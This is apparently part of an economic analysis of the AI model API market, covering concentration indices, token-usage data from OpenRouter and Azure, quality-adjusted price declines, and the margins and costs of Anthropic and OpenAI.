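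Even good financial accounts do not directly give shares of the API market. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that Anthropic gets about 45% of its revenue from its API business. Suppose that two labs each earn $60 billion a year, one with 45% from its API and the other with 25%. The first has $27 billion of their combined $42 billion in API sales, or 64%. The second leads in non-API revenue, so comparing total revenues mixes two markets with different leaders.

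A second difficulty is that two labs with identical sales through cloud companies can report different revenues. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the lab may report revenue of $100 or $80, depending on whether accounting rules treat the lab or the cloud company as the seller. Adding a reseller's revenue to a lab's also counts some dollars twice, because a reseller such as a coding startup pays for its models out of what its own customers pay.

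The third difficulty is that Google does not report its Gemini revenue separately. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an HHI for the API market from company accounts alone. Menlo's 9% share for Google is an estimate that can't be checked against Google's accounts.

A lab's market share also depends on which total is used. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for business AI revenue or spending in 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for AI spending of all kinds. A lab with $10 billion in sales would have 27% of the smallest total and 0.7% of the largest. Menlo's 2026 figure of $176.8 billion is an annual rate based on September spending, according to 岳, although SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) presents it as what businesses will spend in 2026. In a market that grew more than fivefold in a year, actual spending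 over the twelve months would be much lower.

### A falling HHI with unclear origins

One academic paper reports that concentration has fallen steadily. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of token prices, gives this series for the market in which developers and hosts sell model access:

| Quarter | HHI |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 |
| Mid-2024 | 2,650 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 |
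| Early 2026 | 2,086 |

Over the same period, OpenAI's share falls from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13%. The combined share of the four largest firms drops from about 95% to 81%.

The market shares are the weak part of Du's estimate. Du assembled prices for 318 models, technical records for 3,237 and a history of 62 price points, but none of these data measure sales. Du acknowledges that the shares rest on a proxy because data on transaction volumes are missing, but does not specify the proxy or the total to which the shares refer. Most of the result depends on OpenAI's share, which contributes 4,225 points to the first HHI and 1,156 to the last. That drop of 3,069 points is larger than the whole decline in the index.

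DeepSeek's 13% share is hard to reconcile with the surveys of businesses. Menlo gave it 1% of production use in mid-2025, and Tully and colleagues found that all Chinese open-weight models together had 1% of enterprise API use at the end of that year. A 13% share might be realistic for worldwide users or for tokens on some platform, but then the series does not describe business spending, which became more concentrated between late 2025 and September 2026 according to Menlo's figures.

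Du classifies the final value as "moderately concentrated", which is correct only under the 2010 cut-off of 2,500. Under the current cut-off of 1,800, every value in the series indicates a highly concentrated market. Du still concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. An index built on unspecified shares is weak support for that advice, even if the trend's direction is right.

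## Token records and price trends

Du had to estimate market shares without knowing how much each model sells. Companies that pass requests on to models have records of this because they bill by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from two such companies, OpenRouter and Microsoft. One of its four authors also works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft, and both companies sell access to models. The later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only the OpenRouter data.

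OpenRouter is a reseller that offers hundreds of models through one API and reports on its website how many tokens each model processes. The Microsoft records come from the company's cloud service, Azure, and show how many tokens each business customer used on each model from July 2023 to June 2025.

Neither OpenRouter's nor Azure's records cover the whole market, and Demirer and colleagues warn against treating shares in these data as shares of the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app makers, many of them startups, and programming accounts for almost half of recent use. OpenRouter processed over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's model service handled in three months. Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models, and Azure did not yet offer Anthropic's.

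OpenRouter's token shares can look very different from the shares in surveys, because the customers differ and the surveys measure spending. xAI took the lead on OpenRouter after it released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model, in late August 2025. Yet in Menlo's November survey, all developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had only 12% of API spending.

### New leaders in a concentrated market

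The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and the number of hosts grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. These counts are cumulative, so they don't fall when a company leaves. Almost all the new developers release open-weight models, and some only modify a model that another company trained. The number of developers with closed models, whose parameters are kept private, has been 10 since April 2025. This fits what Vipra and Korinek expected, which was that companies would enter easily behind the frontier but that few would enter at it.

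The largest developer on OpenRouter by token share changed several times. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and then xAI overtook both. But concentration stayed roughly the same. The largest developer usually had between 25% and 50% of tokens, and the second-largest between 15% and 30%.

A market can stay concentrated even when its leader keeps changing, because the HHI depends only on the sizes of the shares. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market and rotate places every quarter. The HHI stays at 3,800, although no developer keeps the lead. Each developer averages a third of the market over three quarters, and the HHI calculated from those averages is 3,333. Antitrust agencies have treated swings like these as a sign of competition even where the index is high.

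Models turn over much faster than developers do. The ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Some of the models they displaced came from the same developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

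Concentration is higher within individual uses than on OpenRouter as a whole. Demirer and colleagues calculate an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and of almost 8,000 for translation. They do not claim that each use is a separate antitrust market, but a company that needs a programming model may have fewer good alternatives than the overall figure suggests.

Most of this use also involves models some way behind the frontier. In December 2025, the best model scored over 0.7 on the capability index that the study uses, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. OpenRouter's shares therefore reflect the market for good, affordable models more than the market for the best models, which the prediction is about.

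### How many models a firm uses

OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, because a customer can change models without signing up with another company. The Azure records cover more established firms. In a given month, more than half of them used only one model. The share that used several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms put over 90% of their use on a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting with other models rather than relying on them.

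This is weak evidence about switching between developers, because the records count models rather than developers and cover only Azure. A firm that uses two OpenAI models appears to use more than one provider, while a firm that uses OpenAI's models on Azure and Anthropic's on Amazon's cloud appears to use only one. Ramp's payment records, which distinguish developers, show that many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

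Some of these customers do move their spending. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* describes firms that shift work between the two developers as new releases change which model is best. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

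The price per token is a poor guide to how cheap AI has become, because a token from a 2026 model is worth more to a buyer than one from 2023. A quality-adjusted price instead follows what it costs to get a fixed level of performance. For example, GPT-4 answered 33% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. One can then ask, at each later date, which was the cheapest model that did at least as well. Epoch AI gives these prices:

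| Release date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level or above | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year for the same level because it fits a trend line through all the prices instead of comparing the first with the last. Every drop came from a new model, so the quality-adjusted price could fall sharply even if no company changed the prices of its existing models.

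Other estimates of the decline range from a halving each year to a 900-fold fall:

| Estimate | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, GPT-4-level models | Two years | About 1,000-fold | About 32-fold |
| Epoch AI, several tests and levels | April 2023 to March 2025 | Varies | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| OECD index of language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | Nearly 80%, or 5-fold | About 2-fold |

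The estimates differ mainly because they measure different prices. Demirer and colleagues and Epoch AI track the cheapest model at a given level, even if few people buy it. The OECD combines prices from across the market into one index, which a single very cheap new model should move much less. The difference in dates can't explain the gap by itself, because the OECD's index also covers 2024, when the price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell 125-fold, from $15 to $0.12.

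Epoch AI's range is wide because the rate of decline depends on the test, the level of performance and the length of the series. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on a programming test fell about 9-fold a year over 18 months. The 900-fold figure is for matching GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, and it extrapolates to a full year from a trend line that drops 53-fold in seven months. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the fastest declines, which are also the most recent, will persist.

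All three estimates use the price per token, but buyers care about the cost of a finished task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. The OECD points out that AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

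### What buyers pay

Customers have not spent less per token as models became cheaper. On OpenRouter, the average price stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025 and moved between about $2 and $4 for output tokens. The capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year, as customers used the savings to move to better models. Similarly, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

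In an average week, weighted by tokens, 10.5% of offers of open-weight models changed price, compared with 0.9% of offers of closed models. A closed model usually keeps its launch price, and its successor often starts at the same price. Developers of closed models therefore compete mainly by offering more capability at the same price.

At equal benchmark scores, open-weight models cost about 87% to 90% less than closed ones. Even so, their share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 25% in January 2025, peaked at 45% in August and returned to 25% in December. If open-weight tokens always cost 87% less, those shares correspond to about 4% to 10% of spending.

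Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for why such a large discount attracts so few buyers. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or buyers may care about privacy, customer support and a known brand. If benchmarks do miss differences in quality, the quality-adjusted price has fallen less than estimated, because a cheap model that matches GPT-4 on a test is not a full substitute for it.

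Price competition is imperfect even among the many hosts that offer the same open-weight model, and their prices vary widely. A host with a 10% lower price than usual processed only about 11% more tokens, whereas in Bertrand competition the cheapest seller would win every customer. The estimate reflects more than customers' response to price, because hosts also differ in speed and reliability and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests.

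The decline also differs between cheap and expensive models. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years for those between $0.50 and $5. Above $5 there is no clear trend, and the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices.

These results depend heavily on how Du sorts 60 hand-collected prices into groups. Because the groups are defined by price, a top model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the top group, which hides the decline there. The curve for mid-priced models starts at about $61, twelve times the group's upper limit. The paper uses GPT-4, at $30, both as an example of a top model and as the start of the mid-priced trend. Moving the expensive early models to the top group would probably make prices fall faster in that group and more slowly in the middle one.

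Anthropic's list prices in late 2026 show how much more buyers pay for the most capable models:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

The price of Anthropic's mid-range model has fallen by a third since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while its capability has grown. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has also cut API prices aggressively, and its GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026.

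### Why falling prices do not prove competition

Prices can fall because costs fall, because rivals undercut each other or because investors cover losses. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens drops from $10 to $2, and the old price was $20. A monopolist might lower its price to $8, a firm with strong rivals to $2.20, and a firm whose investors cover its losses to $1.50. The price falls by at least 60% in all three cases. But the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 75% for the monopolist, 9% for the firm with rivals and minus 33% for the subsidised firm.

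A positive gross margin does not by itself prove market power, because developers also have to recover their training costs. In the first section's example, a firm with a serving cost of $2 had to charge $3, a gross margin of 33%, to break even.

Du tries to infer market power from prices alone. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cost far more per token than other models when OpenAI introduced them in late 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide, so OpenAI's higher price must reflect market power.

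The argument assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models cost about the same to run. Du has no data on what either cost to run. DeepSeek could have sold R1 at a loss to win customers, or its costs could have been much lower. Du attributes an 18-fold cut in computation to DeepSeek's model design, which uses only 37 billion of 671 billion parameters for each token. That cut is large compared with the 27-fold difference in price.

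If R1 had removed OpenAI's pricing power, prices should also have stayed low. In Du's comparison, reasoning models were priced at about half as much as other models in early 2025 and 23 times as much a quarter later, when OpenAI released o3 at $10. Each figure reflects only the few models in that quarter's sample, so the swing is weak evidence about the market. Prices at independent hosts would be a better test of R1's costs, because a host with no training costs to recover and no brand to build can't sell below cost for long. Showing that OpenAI had market power would still require knowing the cost of serving o1.

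Anthropic's stock market filing provides better evidence on costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. According to Sacra, the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, and Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity.

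These ratios set an upper limit on the computing cost of serving customers, but they are not gross margins, because the spending also includes computing for research and training. In the second quarter, all of Anthropic's computing cost 48% of revenue, so at least 52% was left after the computing cost of serving customers and before other expenses, although individual products may still have lost money.

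Published margin estimates vary widely. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated the gross margin for that quarter at about 44%. This fits the limit of 52% only if other costs of serving customers, such as support, took another 8% of revenue. The title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. If 85% is a gross margin for the same quarter, Anthropic used more than twice as much computing power for research and training as for serving customers.

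High gross margins have not yet produced monopoly profits. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 15% by its own adjusted measure, but minus 3% including stock-based pay and charges for matching donations. Economies of scale could also explain why the ratio of revenue to computing costs has improved since 2025. When sales grow faster than spending on training, training takes up a smaller share of revenue, even if the markup on each token stays the same.

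OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors. It still relied on investors to cover much of the gap, so its prices were too low, or its sales too small, to pay for the whole business. These figures don't show that OpenAI sold tokens below cost, because its costs include the development of future models.

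Margins could also shrink without any new competitor. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future purchases and leases, most of it for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Once a developer has to pay for capacity even if it sits unused, serving another customer costs little. If demand falls short, the developer has a strong reason to cut prices to fill that capacity.
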